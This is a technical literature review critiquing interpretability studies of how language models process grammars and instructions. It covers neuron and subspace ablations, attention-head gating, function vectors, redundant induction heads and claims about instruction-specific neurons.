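*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) reports a crossed ablation on six models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The study compared hierarchical grammars, in which words form phrases as in real languages, with linear grammars, in which the rules depend only on word positions. A linear rule might put "doesn't" in fifth place, so that "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" is correct and "a woman reads a chapter doesn't" is wrong. The study used three grammars of each kind in English, Italian and Japanese. The prompt explained the task and gave ten labelled sentences, and the model had to answer "Yes" or "No" for an eleventh.

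The researchers measured each neuron's importance by estimating how much the answer would change if the neuron took its activation from a matching sentence with the opposite answer. They use "neuron" to mean an individual entry in the output vectors of the attention and MLP parts. They made the estimates with attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching for all neurons at once, and selected the top 1% of neurons for each grammar. These selections overlapped more between two hierarchical grammars than between a hierarchical and a linear one.

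They then ablated the neurons selected for any hierarchical grammar, an equal number selected for linear grammars, or an equal number chosen at random, replacing the activations with their averages. According to the paper's main text, ablating the hierarchical set did more harm to hierarchical grammars, and ablating the linear set did more harm to linear ones. Together these results would be a double dissociation, but the paper's significance tests support only one of them. The accuracies below are averages over the three grammars and six models. The p-values give the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the hierarchical and linear sets were equally harmful.

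| Language | Accuracy before ablation, hierarchical | Accuracy before ablation, linear | p-value on hierarchical grammars | p-value on linear grammars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.6% | 63.2% | < 0.001 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 75.5% | 58.1% | < 0.001 | 0.33 |
| Japanese | 75.8% | 69.6% | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Statistically, the ablation results show a single dissociation. On hierarchical grammars, ablating the hierarchical set did clearly more harm than ablating the other set in all three languages. On linear grammars, the two sets did not differ significantly in any language, though the test statistic for Japanese suggests that the hierarchical set did more harm there too. In English and Japanese, ablating the hierarchical set also harmed performance on linear grammars significantly more than random ablation did.

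One possible reason is that the models were poor at linear grammars to begin with, so ablation had little ability to remove. On the Italian grammar in which every determiner has to agree with the last noun, the six models scored between 38% and 51%, while guessing scores 50%.

Matching the sizes of the two sets may also have weakened the test. Linear grammars had less in common with one another, so their combined set of neurons was about twice as large as the hierarchical one, and the researchers cut it to the same size. They therefore ablated all the neurons selected for hierarchical grammars but only about half of those selected for linear grammars. This was a sensible precaution against general damage, but it could have made any effect of ablating the linear set harder to detect.

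The result could also reflect a real one-way dependency. A model that judges whether "doesn't" is in the right place may still use the hierarchical neurons to process the rest of the sentence as ordinary language, and also need other neurons for the position rule. The p-values can't distinguish this explanation from the other two.

The researchers repeated the experiment with invented words, as in "a wug ungos the snorfle", to check whether the neurons were only responding to familiar text. Ablating the English hierarchical set harmed performance on hierarchical nonsense sentences more than ablating the English linear set did (p = 0.004). On linear nonsense sentences, the effects of ablating the two sets again did not differ significantly (p = 0.41). This suggests that the hierarchical neurons respond to sentence structure even without familiar words. It doesn't establish a double dissociation,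 which would also require ablating the linear set to do significantly more harm on linear sentences.

### One-way side effects in a running model

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied how changing one behaviour affects others. Their experiment has two advantages over the nine-task study. They made the changes while the model was running. They also removed the same number of directions for every behaviour, so differences in subspace size can't explain the one-way effects they found.

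They studied sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusals of several categories of request in six models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each category, they took pairs of prompts, one encouraging the behaviour and one discouraging it, and computed the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token. They then centred these differences and found the two directions along which they varied most, which span the category's subspace.

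To measure how much two subspaces have in common, Sharma and colleagues matched up their directions as closely as possible and averaged the squared cosines of the angles between them:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂) / 2

Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The overlap of X with Y always equals the overlap of Y with X, so overlap alone can't explain why one task depends on another but not the reverse.

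The effect of removing a subspace is measured by how far the removal shifts the model's preference between two labels, such as "refuse" and "comply". The preference is the difference between the labels' log-probabilities, so a shift of 4 multiplies or divides the odds of one label over the other by about 55. The table gives the average size of the shift for the refusal categories over each model's last 12 layers.

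| Model | Category's own subspace removed | Another category's subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

On average, removing another category's subspace affected a category 91% to 96% as much as removing that category's own subspace. This is close to what a single shared mechanism would produce, but Sharma and colleagues also found clear asymmetries. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected some of the other categories, while removing those categories' subspaces had little effect on deceptive requests. Behaviours can therefore have widely shared representations and still have one-way side effects on each other.

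Sharma and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how closely each subspace aligns with the directions that track the model's final choice. Side effects were largest when two categories overlapped and the removed subspace was also closely aligned with those directions. This makes sense, but it is partly built into the method, because they picked the directions whose activity correlated with the preference between the labels and then used the same preference to measure the side effects.

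The shared choice between two labels may also account for much of the spread from one category to another. The researchers removed the decision directions from each subspace before measuring overlap, because otherwise all the categories looked alike. But they intervened on the model using the original subspaces, which still included the decision signal. Removing one category's subspace could therefore have disrupted the choice between refusing and complying for every category.

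The paper calls the categories with broad effects "upstream control points", but the experiment doesn't show that the model processes these categories earlier, since each comparison removed the subspaces at the same layer. The link between overlap and side effects also isn't consistent across models. The correlation was about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B, which accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation, and about 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B. Mistral Small 24B showed a different trend.

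The random control is also fairly weak. The removed subspaces contain the directions along which the differences between prompts vary most, while a random plane in a space of thousands of dimensions usually captures very little of the model's activity. Removing equally active directions unrelated to refusal would be a stricter test of whether the damage is specific.

These side effects may not carry over to the constraints in the nine-task study. All the refusal categories end in the same choice between two labels, so they almost certainly share some mechanism. Keeping to a word count and staying on topic don't share a final step like this. A shift between two labels also doesn't show how the text of a full response would change.

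## Which attention heads does instruction-following depend on?

Experiments on attention heads usually measure the model's own answers, so they avoid the main weakness of the probe results. They have not identified a fixed set of heads that all instruction-following depends on. In Llama 3.2 3B, following a written instruction and picking up a task from examples depend on partly different heads, and some heads seem to serve several similar instructions. But a model can often do the same task with many different sets of heads, so a head that is essential in one experiment may appear unnecessary in another.

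### One gate per head

The effect of removing an attention head depends on which other heads are still working, and a model can have a thousand heads. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) therefore adjusts all the heads together instead of ablating them one at a time. It multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, called its gate, before the output reaches the residual stream. A gate of 1 leaves the output unchanged, 0.5 halves it, and 0 removes it, which is called zero ablation. The model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser searches for the gates that make the correct text most probable.

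A single search would leave many gates ambiguous. If a gate ends up near 1, the head may be helping with the task, or it may have no effect, so that nothing moved the gate from where it started. Nam and colleagues resolve this by adding a slight pressure on the gates. The optimiser minimises

L(G) = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

The first sum measures prediction error over the prompts x and their correct texts y. The second sum is over the gates. The function σ⁻¹ converts a gate's value into log-odds, which rise as the gate opens. The researchers cap the second sum's influence so that prediction error matters more.

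They first fit the gates with λ = 0. Starting from that result, they fit them twice more, once with a positive λ that favours open gates (giving G⁺) and once with a negative λ that favours closed ones (giving G⁻). The pressure barely moves the gate of a head that affects the task, but it opens or closes the gate of a head that doesn't. This sorts the heads into three roles:

| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Effect of ablating the head |
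|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | No change |

The paper's text gives a different formula for irrelevance from the one in the table, G⁻ × (1 − G⁺), which must be a mistake. It gives a perfectly irrelevant head (G⁺ = 1, G⁻ = 0) a score of 0, while the table's formula gives it a score of 1.

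Nam and colleagues checked the scores by ranking the heads by each score and switching them off in that order, with the remaining gates set to G⁺. The correct text became less probable when they switched off facilitating heads and more probable when they switched off interfering ones. Switching off irrelevant heads made almost no difference. The scores therefore predict how switching off heads affects the model's output, though they don't show what any head computes.

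### Suppressing examples or instructions

A head can facilitate a task for several reasons. To give the antonym of "hot" after seeing ten pairs of antonyms, a model has to infer from the pairs that the task is to give antonyms, and then retrieve "cold" as the antonym of "hot". Gates fitted to this task will keep the heads for both steps. Nam and colleagues wanted to separate in-context learning, which is inferring a task from examples in the prompt, from following a written description of the same task.

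The study used six word tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising words, naming the capitals of countries, translating English into French, putting present-tense verbs into the past tense, and making singular nouns plural. Each task had two prompt formats, one with ten worked examples and the other with an instruction and a single example. The correct answers were the same in both.

The researchers then fitted one set of gates to make the model good at one format and bad at the other:

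contrastive loss = loss on the format to keep − loss on the format to suppress

Minimising this difference lowers the error on the first format and raises it on the second. (As printed, the pressure term appears in both losses with the same λ, so it cancels out. The paper specifies a negative λ, so the fit presumably applied the pressure in some other way.) The researchers fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth, holding out each task in turn. All of these tests used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct.

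These are the accuracies for singular-plural when it was the held-out task:

| Gates | Ten examples | Instruction and one example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Fitted to keep examples and suppress instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Fitted to keep instructions and suppress examples | 0% | 21% |

The first set of gates separates the formats almost perfectly, but the second set does not, because accuracy on instructions also falls by 77 points. The paper's description of this drop as more modest is true only in comparison with a fall to zero.

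Performance in the suppressed format generally collapsed on the held-out tasks, but performance in the kept format did not always hold up. Nam and colleagues report that performance from instructions stayed robust on three of the six tasks (capitals, French and past tenses), and performance from examples on four (capitalising, French, past tenses and plurals). Only French and past tenses are on both lists, so only these two tasks show a clean double dissociation, while antonyms are on neither. Nam and colleagues suggest that on some tasks, the heads that identify the task may also help perform it.

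The instruction prompts include one example, which complicates the comparison. This matters little when the gates suppress examples, because a model that scores zero with ten examples is unlikely to benefit much from one. It could matter more when the gates must preserve performance with ten examples while destroying it with an instruction and one example, because they could do this partly by making the model need more examples. Testing the same gates on an instruction alone, and on one example alone, would show how much of the effect is due to the instruction.

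The fit also searches for gates that make the model fail on one format. Success shows that such gates exist, but not that the intact model handles the two formats separately. A useful test would be to run the same procedure on two formats that differ only superficially, such as ten examples laid out as questions and answers and ten examples joined by arrows. If gates could separate those just as well, the original result would be little evidence about instructions.

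When the researchers fitted gates to suppress instructions for five tasks, the model usually failed to follow the instruction for the held-out sixth task as well. If every instruction had its own heads, the sixth should have been largely unaffected. In tasks such as plurals, damage to the heads that produce the answer can't explain this failure, because the model still reached 92% accuracy from examples with the same gates. The model therefore probably uses some of the same heads to work out what each of these instructions asks for.

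This is better evidence for a shared mechanism than a shared probe direction would be, because it comes from the model's output. But all six instructions ask for a short answer that depends on one word. Keeping to a word limit or a formal tone throughout a long response may require quite different heads.

### Function vectors from instructions and examples

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the same two formats with a method that adds information to the model instead of removing it. A function vector is a vector, built from the outputs of attention heads, that makes a model perform a task when an experimenter adds it to another prompt. Todd and colleagues had developed the method for worked examples, and Davidson and colleagues extended it to instructions:

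1. They ran the model on prompts made of an instruction and a query, such as "Map a country to its capital city" and "Egypt". They kept the prompts that the model answered correctly and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They replaced the instruction with uninformative text. This was either text sampled from the model, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task, chosen to be about as probable as the original.
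3. On these uninformative prompts, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. They repeated this for every head.
4. They picked the 20 heads with the largest effects across the tasks. For each task, they added up those heads' average outputs, and the sum is the task's function vector.

The method is the same for worked examples, except that the uninformative prompt contains the same examples with their answers shuffled. The researchers tested the vectors by adding them to the residual stream about a third of the way up the model. With no instruction or examples in the prompt, the best models answered fewer than 20% of queries correctly. Adding the vector from instructions raised this to over 50%.

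If both formats led to the same internal description of the task, the two procedures should pick mostly the same heads. They shared only 7 of their top 20 heads in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and only 4 in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. This is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 would share on average about 0.6 heads in the smaller model, which has 672, and 0.4 in the larger, which has 1,024. The formats therefore depend on partly overlapping sets of heads, which fits Nam and colleagues' finding that gates could separate them on some tasks but not on others.

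The cut-off of 20 affects these numbers. Davidson and colleagues found that the best heads had much larger effects for examples than for instructions, which suggests that more heads help interpret an instruction. When many heads have similar small effects, which ones reach the top 20 is partly arbitrary, and that alone would reduce the overlap. But the heads chosen for instructions were fairly stable across the different kinds of uninformative text and across short and long instructions, so noise probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

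### Do the two vectors carry different information?

Davidson and colleagues also added both vectors at once. This gave higher accuracy than either vector alone in every model they focus on except the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They take this as evidence that the vectors carry complementary information. But adding two vectors also makes a larger change than adding one, so as a control they added the same vector twice. In some models and tests, this worked about as well as adding both, so at least part of the benefit comes from steering the model more strongly towards the same task.

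The researchers also took the heads they had found with one format and added up those heads' average outputs on the other. Accuracy was lower than with matched heads and outputs, as expected if the formats use different heads. The drop was usually smaller with instruction heads recorded on examples than with example heads recorded on instructions. Adding the outputs of the lowest-scoring heads, or of heads unrelated to either format, gave no improvement over adding nothing.

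Davidson and colleagues infer that the heads for interpreting instructions also play a minor part in learning from examples, while the heads for learning from examples are less useful for instructions. This asymmetry resembles the one-way links between tasks in the nine-task study, though Davidson and colleagues measured the model's answers. It may also arise partly because examples generally produce stronger function vectors, so a mixed vector built from outputs recorded on examples could have an advantage whichever heads it came from.

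Training after the initial text-prediction stage seems to affect mainly the instruction heads. In the base models, the heads identified only with instructions were on average several layers deeper than the heads identified with examples, but in the instruction-tuned versions the two groups were at almost the same depth. The number of heads shared by the two formats did not change. In OLMo 2, a model family whose developers released versions from several stages of training, instruction vectors became more effective after training on sample responses and again after training on people's preferences between responses. The final stage of reinforcement learning added little.

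### Shared heads with different outputs

Different instructions may depend on the same attention heads without sharing an activation direction. Davidson and colleagues build function vectors from the same 20 heads for every task, and only the heads' outputs differ. The vectors for capitals and antonyms can therefore point in unrelated directions. If they do, ablating the heads would harm both tasks, but projecting out one task's direction might leave the other task intact.

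Rocchetti and Ferrara could have missed this kind of sharing in their nine-task study, because they looked for directions common to several tasks. Nam and colleagues' gates would detect it, because they act on the whole output of a head. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, although they concern different kinds of instruction.

The evidence from function vectors also has limits. Davidson and colleagues chose one set of heads for all tasks without testing whether each task would do better with its own. The vectors work, which shows that a common set is sufficient for many simple tasks, but showing that it is necessary would take an ablation. The method inserts one head's output at a time, so it misses heads that help only in combination. It also records heads only at the last token of the prompt, so it misses any head that acts earlier, while the model is processing the instruction.

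### Choosing between an image and a text

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, looked at heads at the position of the instruction in multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Each prompt paired an image with a passage that supported a different answer to the same question, and included an instruction to rely on one of the two. A model follows the instruction if it gives the answer from that source.

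The researchers blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens, three layers at a time, to trace how information reaches the answer. Blocking attention from the answer directly to the image or passage made little difference, but blocking it from the instruction tokens to the image or passage did much more harm. The effect was specific to the words that named the source to follow, because blocking the same routes to a phrase about the answer's format had little effect, even when the researchers swapped the order of the two phrases. So in these models, information from the image or passage seems to reach the answer through the instruction tokens.

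Zhang and colleagues scored each head by how much its output at the instruction tokens favours the answer from the correct source over the answer from the other source. A few heads in the later layers had strong effects. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the team set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the instruction tokens and tested prompts on which the intact model had always followed the instruction. Blocking 40 heads, about 5% of the total, lowered the share of correct answers by around 60 percentage points when the instruction was to follow the text. Blocking 40 random heads had little effect.

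Amplifying the top 30 heads could improve instruction-following. On prompts where the model had relied on the wrong source every time, multiplying these heads' outputs made it follow the instruction in up to about 60% of cases. Too much amplification damaged the model's general language ability, and when the outputs were multiplied by 18, the model almost never followed the instruction.

The heads for following text and for following images were mostly different. Only five heads were in the top 40 for both, and blocking just those five had a negligible effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing the right source requires the heads specific to that source. But this conclusion relies on comparing the effect of blocking five heads with the effect of blocking up to 40. A fairer test would compare blocking the five shared heads with blocking five equally high-scoring heads from only one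 list.

The small overlap is also consistent with a simpler explanation. A head that interprets the instruction and selects the right source should be useful whichever source the instruction names, so it should appear on both lists. The other 35 heads on each list favour the correct answer for only one source. They may carry that source's content to the instruction tokens, while other components determine how much weight it gets. Blocking them would then cause wrong answers by removing the evidence, even if the model were still following the instruction.

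Blocking these heads had little effect on other kinds of instruction-following. Accuracy on IFEval fell from 66.4% to 65.3%, which could be chance on a benchmark of that size. Accuracy on questions about text in images stayed at about 63%, and accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 68.3% to 66.9%. The researchers blocked at most 30 heads in these tests, which they say is enough to substantially weaken the choice between sources.

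The IFEval result is direct evidence that instructions don't all depend on one small set of heads. If the model used the same heads to keep to a format and to choose between sources, blocking them should have harmed both. However, this is only a single dissociation. Blocking the heads that matter most for IFEval and testing how the model chooses between sources would show whether the separation also holds in the other direction.

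### How many heads are enough?

Blocking 5% of the heads can do a lot of damage, which makes it tempting to conclude that only a few heads matter. Nam and colleagues' results show why this doesn't follow. They fitted gates for three kinds of task in four Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and repeated each fit ten times from different random starting points. In an average fit for tasks about syntax, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating and almost two-thirds were irrelevant. But it was a different quarter each time. The table shows the range across the four models:

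| Task | Heads that facilitated in all ten fits | Heads that facilitated in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

If a task had only one workable set of heads, every fit should find it, and the two columns would match. If each fit picked a quarter of the heads at random, almost no heads would facilitate in all ten fits, and about 95% would facilitate in at least one (1 − 0.744¹⁰). The results for syntax lie between these extremes. A few heads are almost always needed, but the rest of a working set can vary widely.

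Syntax tasks are therefore sparse in only one sense. A quarter of the heads is enough to perform them, but most heads belong to at least one sufficient set. Someone who ran only one fit would get a short list of heads and could easily mistake it for the mechanism the model uses.

Some of the variation may come from the method. When the optimiser closes gates, the remaining heads have to work without many of the model's usual parts. A head can become essential in that reduced model even if removing it from the intact one would change nothing. The fits show what the heads can do in various combinations, but in ordinary use all the heads are active, and several of these combinations may contribute at once.

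Results are more consistent for mathematics, perhaps because a long solution needs so many abilities that fewer heads are spare. Similarly, a prompt that asks for a formal email under 50 words long that avoids a certain topic might leave fewer spare heads to substitute for others than a prompt that asks for an antonym.

### Backup heads

When an experimenter ablates a head, other heads can change what they do and make up for part of the lost effect. Researchers call this self-repair, and they call the heads that compensate backup heads. Suppose head A adds 3 to the score of the correct answer and head B adds nothing. Removing A changes the input to B, and B now adds 2. The score falls by only 1, so the ablation understates A's normal contribution by two-thirds.

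Redundancy has a similar effect when two heads supply the same signal and either is enough, although no head changes its behaviour. In both cases, ablating heads one at a time makes them look less important than they are.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from copying, which is much simpler than following instructions. When a sequence of tokens appears twice in a text, a model can predict the second occurrence from the first. Researchers attribute this to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Wang tested whether the five clearest induction heads in a model account for its copying.

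To find other heads that might contribute, Wang compared the directions in which each head writes to the residual stream with the directions that later heads read:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W describes what the earlier head writes, R describes what the later head reads, and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a matrix. The coefficient C is higher when the two heads' strongest directions line up. It depends only on the model's weights, so it shows which heads could exchange information but not whether they do. An algorithm then grouped strongly connected heads into communities, and Wang ablated the community that contained most of the induction heads.

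The test text was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Wang ablated each head by replacing its output with its average output, and measured copying by how much better the model predicted the second block than the first. The table shows how much of this advantage each ablation removed. The last column shows the median result for random sets of heads from outside the community, each the same size as the community.

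| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
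| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-2-medium is the most striking case. It copied almost perfectly without its five clearest induction heads, yet lost nearly all of the ability when Wang removed the rest of the community too. An experimenter who ablated only the five heads would have concluded that they hardly matter. (Figures above 100% mean that the model predicted the copy worse than the original block.)

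The evidence is weaker in some of the other models. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads did almost as much damage as removing the five induction heads, which Wang treats as a caveat. The community in GPT-2-large contains a quarter of the model's heads, and removing that many at random also hurt copying noticeably. In Pythia-2.8B, the community is so large that Wang could not draw a separate control set with the same number of heads in each layer.

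Results for GPT-2 show that ablating only part of a group of heads can understate the group's importance. The community has 25 heads besides the five induction heads. One of them passes on information about the previous token, and removing it alone reduced the copying advantage by 1.9%. Removing the other 24 reduced it by 13.5%. Removing all 25 reduced it by 72.9%, far more than the sum of the two, so the model can apparently manage without either part as long as it has the other.

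Wang attributes this pattern to redundancy and self-repair. The ablations measure only copying, so they can't show whether the remaining heads changed their behavior in response or had been contributing all along. The choice of five heads also matters because a larger model may have more than five induction heads, in which case some of the supposed backups are ordinary induction heads that ranked sixth or lower.

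### Redundancy and links between tasks

None of Wang's models were instruction-tuned, so the results don't show how redundant attention heads are for instructions. Other work suggests some redundancy. Nam and colleagues found the same turnover of heads in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B as in the base models, with 0.7% of heads facilitating syntax tasks in every fit and 73% in at least one. Davidson and colleagues measured small, widely spread effects for instruction heads, which also suggests that many heads contribute.

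Redundancy can make tasks look separate when they share a head. Suppose one head helps a model keep to a word limit and write formally, and a second head can take over for formal writing but not for word limits. Ablating only the first head makes the model worse at keeping to the word limit but not at writing formally, while ablating only the second harms neither task. An experimenter who ablated one head at a time would conclude that formal writing doesn't depend on either, and would find the shared dependency only by ablating both together.

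Self-repair can't explain why Rocchetti and Ferrara found so few links in their nine-task study, because they erased information from recorded activations, so no backup head could respond. However, copies of the information in other directions could still have kept a probe accurate.

In a running model, an experimenter has to remove heads in groups. To compare two constraints, the experimenter would fit gates many times for each, collect every head that is facilitating in at least one fit, and ablate each constraint's set in turn while measuring compliance with both. These sets could include most of the model's heads, as they do for syntax, and removing that many would damage almost everything the model does. A practical compromise is to ablate groups of increasing size, compare each with random groups of the same size, and look for a size at which one constraint fails while the other still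 holds.

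## Are there neurons that serve instructions in particular?

A neuron could serve instructions in particular by helping a model follow all kinds of instructions while mattering little to its other abilities, or by helping with only one kind of instruction. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* claims to have found both sorts of neuron, but its only evidence is how often they are active. Other experiments have shown that changing eight neurons can make a model perform a task and that changing three can ruin a model, but neither result shows that those neurons are specific to instructions.

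### Counting how often a neuron is active

The researchers first built HexaInst, a dataset of 1,200 instructions in six categories: classification, code, general questions, open-ended generation, mathematics and summarisation. The language model DeepSeek R1 wrote half of each category, and the other half came from existing datasets. The researchers count almost any request as an instruction, including "Who was the first female presenter of Blue Peter?" The categories are kinds of task, not constraints such as a word limit.

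Their method, SPARCOM, takes one instruction at a time and works out the share of its tokens on which each MLP neuron is active:

p = tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero / all tokens

A neuron that is active on 18 of 20 tokens has p = 0.9. SPARCOM ranks the neurons of all layers by p, and the top-ranked ones are the "instruction-specific neurons" for that instruction.

To compare two instructions, the researchers used the Jaccard overlap of their two sets of neurons, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

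J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one instruction selects neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another selects 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of the six neurons, so J is 0.33. J is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they share no neurons.

The researchers sampled 50 instructions from each category. For each pair of categories, they averaged J over the 2,500 pairings of instructions. They tested two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, Mistral 7B and a Qwen model. Overlap was highest within a category, especially for classification, summarisation, code and mathematics. Classification and summarisation also overlapped a good deal with each other. The researchers interpret neurons shared across categories as serving instruction processing in general, and the rest as specialised.

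### What the overlaps can show

The cut-off determines how sparse the sets are. If SPARCOM keeps the top 1%, 1% of the neurons will count as instruction-specific for any text, even if it contains no instruction. The paper describes the cut-off as a percentile in the text but as a fixed threshold on p in the formula, and it gives no value for either. This makes the overlaps hard to interpret, because two random sets would have a J of about 0.005 if each held 1% of the neurons, 0.05 if each held 10% and 0.33 if each held half.

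The ranking also doesn't compare instructions with anything else. A neuron that is active on every token of every text would rank at the top in all six categories and be counted as a general instruction neuron. SPARCOM was inspired by a method that finds language-specific neurons using the entropy of their activity across languages. Entropy is low when a neuron is active mostly in one language, so that method would pick a neuron active on 80% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in other languages, but not one active on 80% of tokens in every language. SPARCOM's formulas have no such step, and HexaInst has no ordinary text for comparison.

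Even neurons selected by contrasting languages may not be useful. *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reports that such neurons did not help transfer between languages.

A frequently active neuron may also have little effect. In these models, an MLP neuron's contribution is the product of a gate and a second number, and SPARCOM's formula uses only the gate. If the second number is close to zero, a neuron can count as active on every token while adding almost nothing to the residual stream. Conversely, a neuron that is active only on the word "JSON" might determine the format of the whole response, but in a 20-token prompt its p would be 0.05, and SPARCOM would not select it.

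Shared vocabulary could produce much of the overlap within categories. Mathematics prompts contain many digits, and coding prompts mention lists, arrays and programming languages. The researchers asked DeepSeek specifically for sentiment classification prompts, so the classification category is narrower than its name suggests. The collected classification and summarisation prompts both come from the FLAN collection, so similar phrasing might explain why those two categories overlap, though the researchers attribute this overlap to shared skills.

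They gave every category the same mix of sources so that one could separate the effects of source and task, but they pooled the sources when reporting overlaps. A stricter test would use prompts with the same words but different requests, such as "Summarise this review, don't classify it" and "Classify this review, don't summarise it".

### Layers, tuning and experts

In the Llama and Mistral models, the selected neurons were concentrated in the early and last layers, with few in the middle. The researchers suggest that the early layers encode the instruction, the middle layers process its meaning and the last layers produce the response. The distribution was similar across all six categories and, in most models, before and after tuning. They take this as a sign of a common mechanism for instructions. It could equally be a property of the layers that appears with any text, and plotting the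 same distribution for an encyclopedia article would show which explanation is right.

Tuning changed which neurons SPARCOM selected. For the same instruction, the overlap between the base and tuned models was 0.51 to 0.62 in the two Llama models, 0.38 to 0.43 in Mistral and 0.44 to 0.59 in Qwen. If the two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.62 means they share 77% of their neurons, and 0.38 means 55%. In Llama and Mistral, the overlap differed little across the six instruction categories, so tuning seems to have shifted activity broadly rather than for particular kinds of instruction. The researchers also say that tuned models have more instruction-specific neurons. This makes sense only if they used a fixed threshold, because a percentile cut-off would keep the total constant.

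The Qwen model is a mixture-of-experts model. The MLP part of a layer consists of sixty smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses four of them for each token. The researchers recorded how often the router chose each expert for each instruction and correlated these frequencies between instructions. Instructions in the same category had more similar frequencies, most clearly in classification, code and mathematics.

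For the same instruction, the correlations between the base and tuned versions were 0.91 to 0.94. The researchers conclude that tuning changes the neurons inside the experts more than it changes which experts are chosen. But they measured the two changes differently. With a cut-off of 0.80, a neuron whose p falls from 0.81 to 0.79 drops out of the set, though such a small change would barely affect a correlation. A fair comparison would require correlating the neurons' frequencies as well.

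The paper also lists the five busiest experts for each category, and the lists are very similar. Expert 52 is on all six lists in the tuned model, and 25 of the 30 places are the same before and after tuning. But the lists give each expert's number without its layer, so the counts seem to combine experts that have the same number in different layers. Those are separate networks, so we can learn little about any one of them from the combined count.

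The paper's abstract refers to the "critical role" of these neurons and experts in carrying out instructions. But the researchers did not ablate or alter any of them, and they leave using them to future work. SPARCOM therefore shows only that different requests go with different patterns of activity, as we would expect for any texts that differ in content.

### Eight neurons that switch on a task

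Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, looked for neurons by their effect on the answer. Their neurons are not those of the MLP. Each is one entry in the output of an attention head, before the head adds that output to the residual stream, and Qwen 3 8B has 147,456 of them. The search for a task's neurons has four steps:

1. Record each neuron's average activation at the last token of prompts with ten worked examples, and again on prompts with only a query. The difference, d, is the neuron's typical response to the examples.
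2. Estimate how much adding d would raise the score of the correct answer. The estimate is d times the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with the neuron's activation.
3. Keep the n neurons with the highest estimates.
4. Let an optimiser adjust the strength of each neuron and swap neurons in and out, estimating the effects again after every step.

The researchers then gave the model a bare query, such as "Ecuador", and added the chosen amounts to the chosen neurons. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was right. Six of the twelve tasks were extractive, meaning the answer is already in the query (such as picking the fruit from three words). The other six were abstractive (such as naming the capital of Ecuador). The table gives the average accuracy on new queries.

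| Neurons changed | Llama 3.2 3B, abstractive | Qwen 3 8B, abstractive | Gemma 3 4B, abstractive | Llama 3.2 3B, extractive | Qwen 3 8B, extractive | Gemma 3 4B, extractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4% | 1% | 28% | 3% | 13% |
| 8 | 63% | 54% | 51% | 79% | 76% | 70% |
| 16 | 78% | 70% | 65% | 90% | 92% | 78% |
| 64 | 75% | 73% | 72% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

Even 64 neurons are less than 0.1% of those available in any of the three models. With eight neurons, the fourth step roughly doubled accuracy on the abstractive tasks. In Llama, for example, accuracy was 31% without this step. The step helped less as the number of neurons grew, and with 64 neurons in Gemma, a simpler version of the method did slightly better on these tasks.

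The fourth step helps because a neuron's effect depends on how strongly it is changed and on what else is changed. Ernst and colleagues examined the 16 neurons in Llama with the highest estimates for translating into French. Some lowered the score of the correct word when changed alone. The best multiplier also differed from neuron to neuron.

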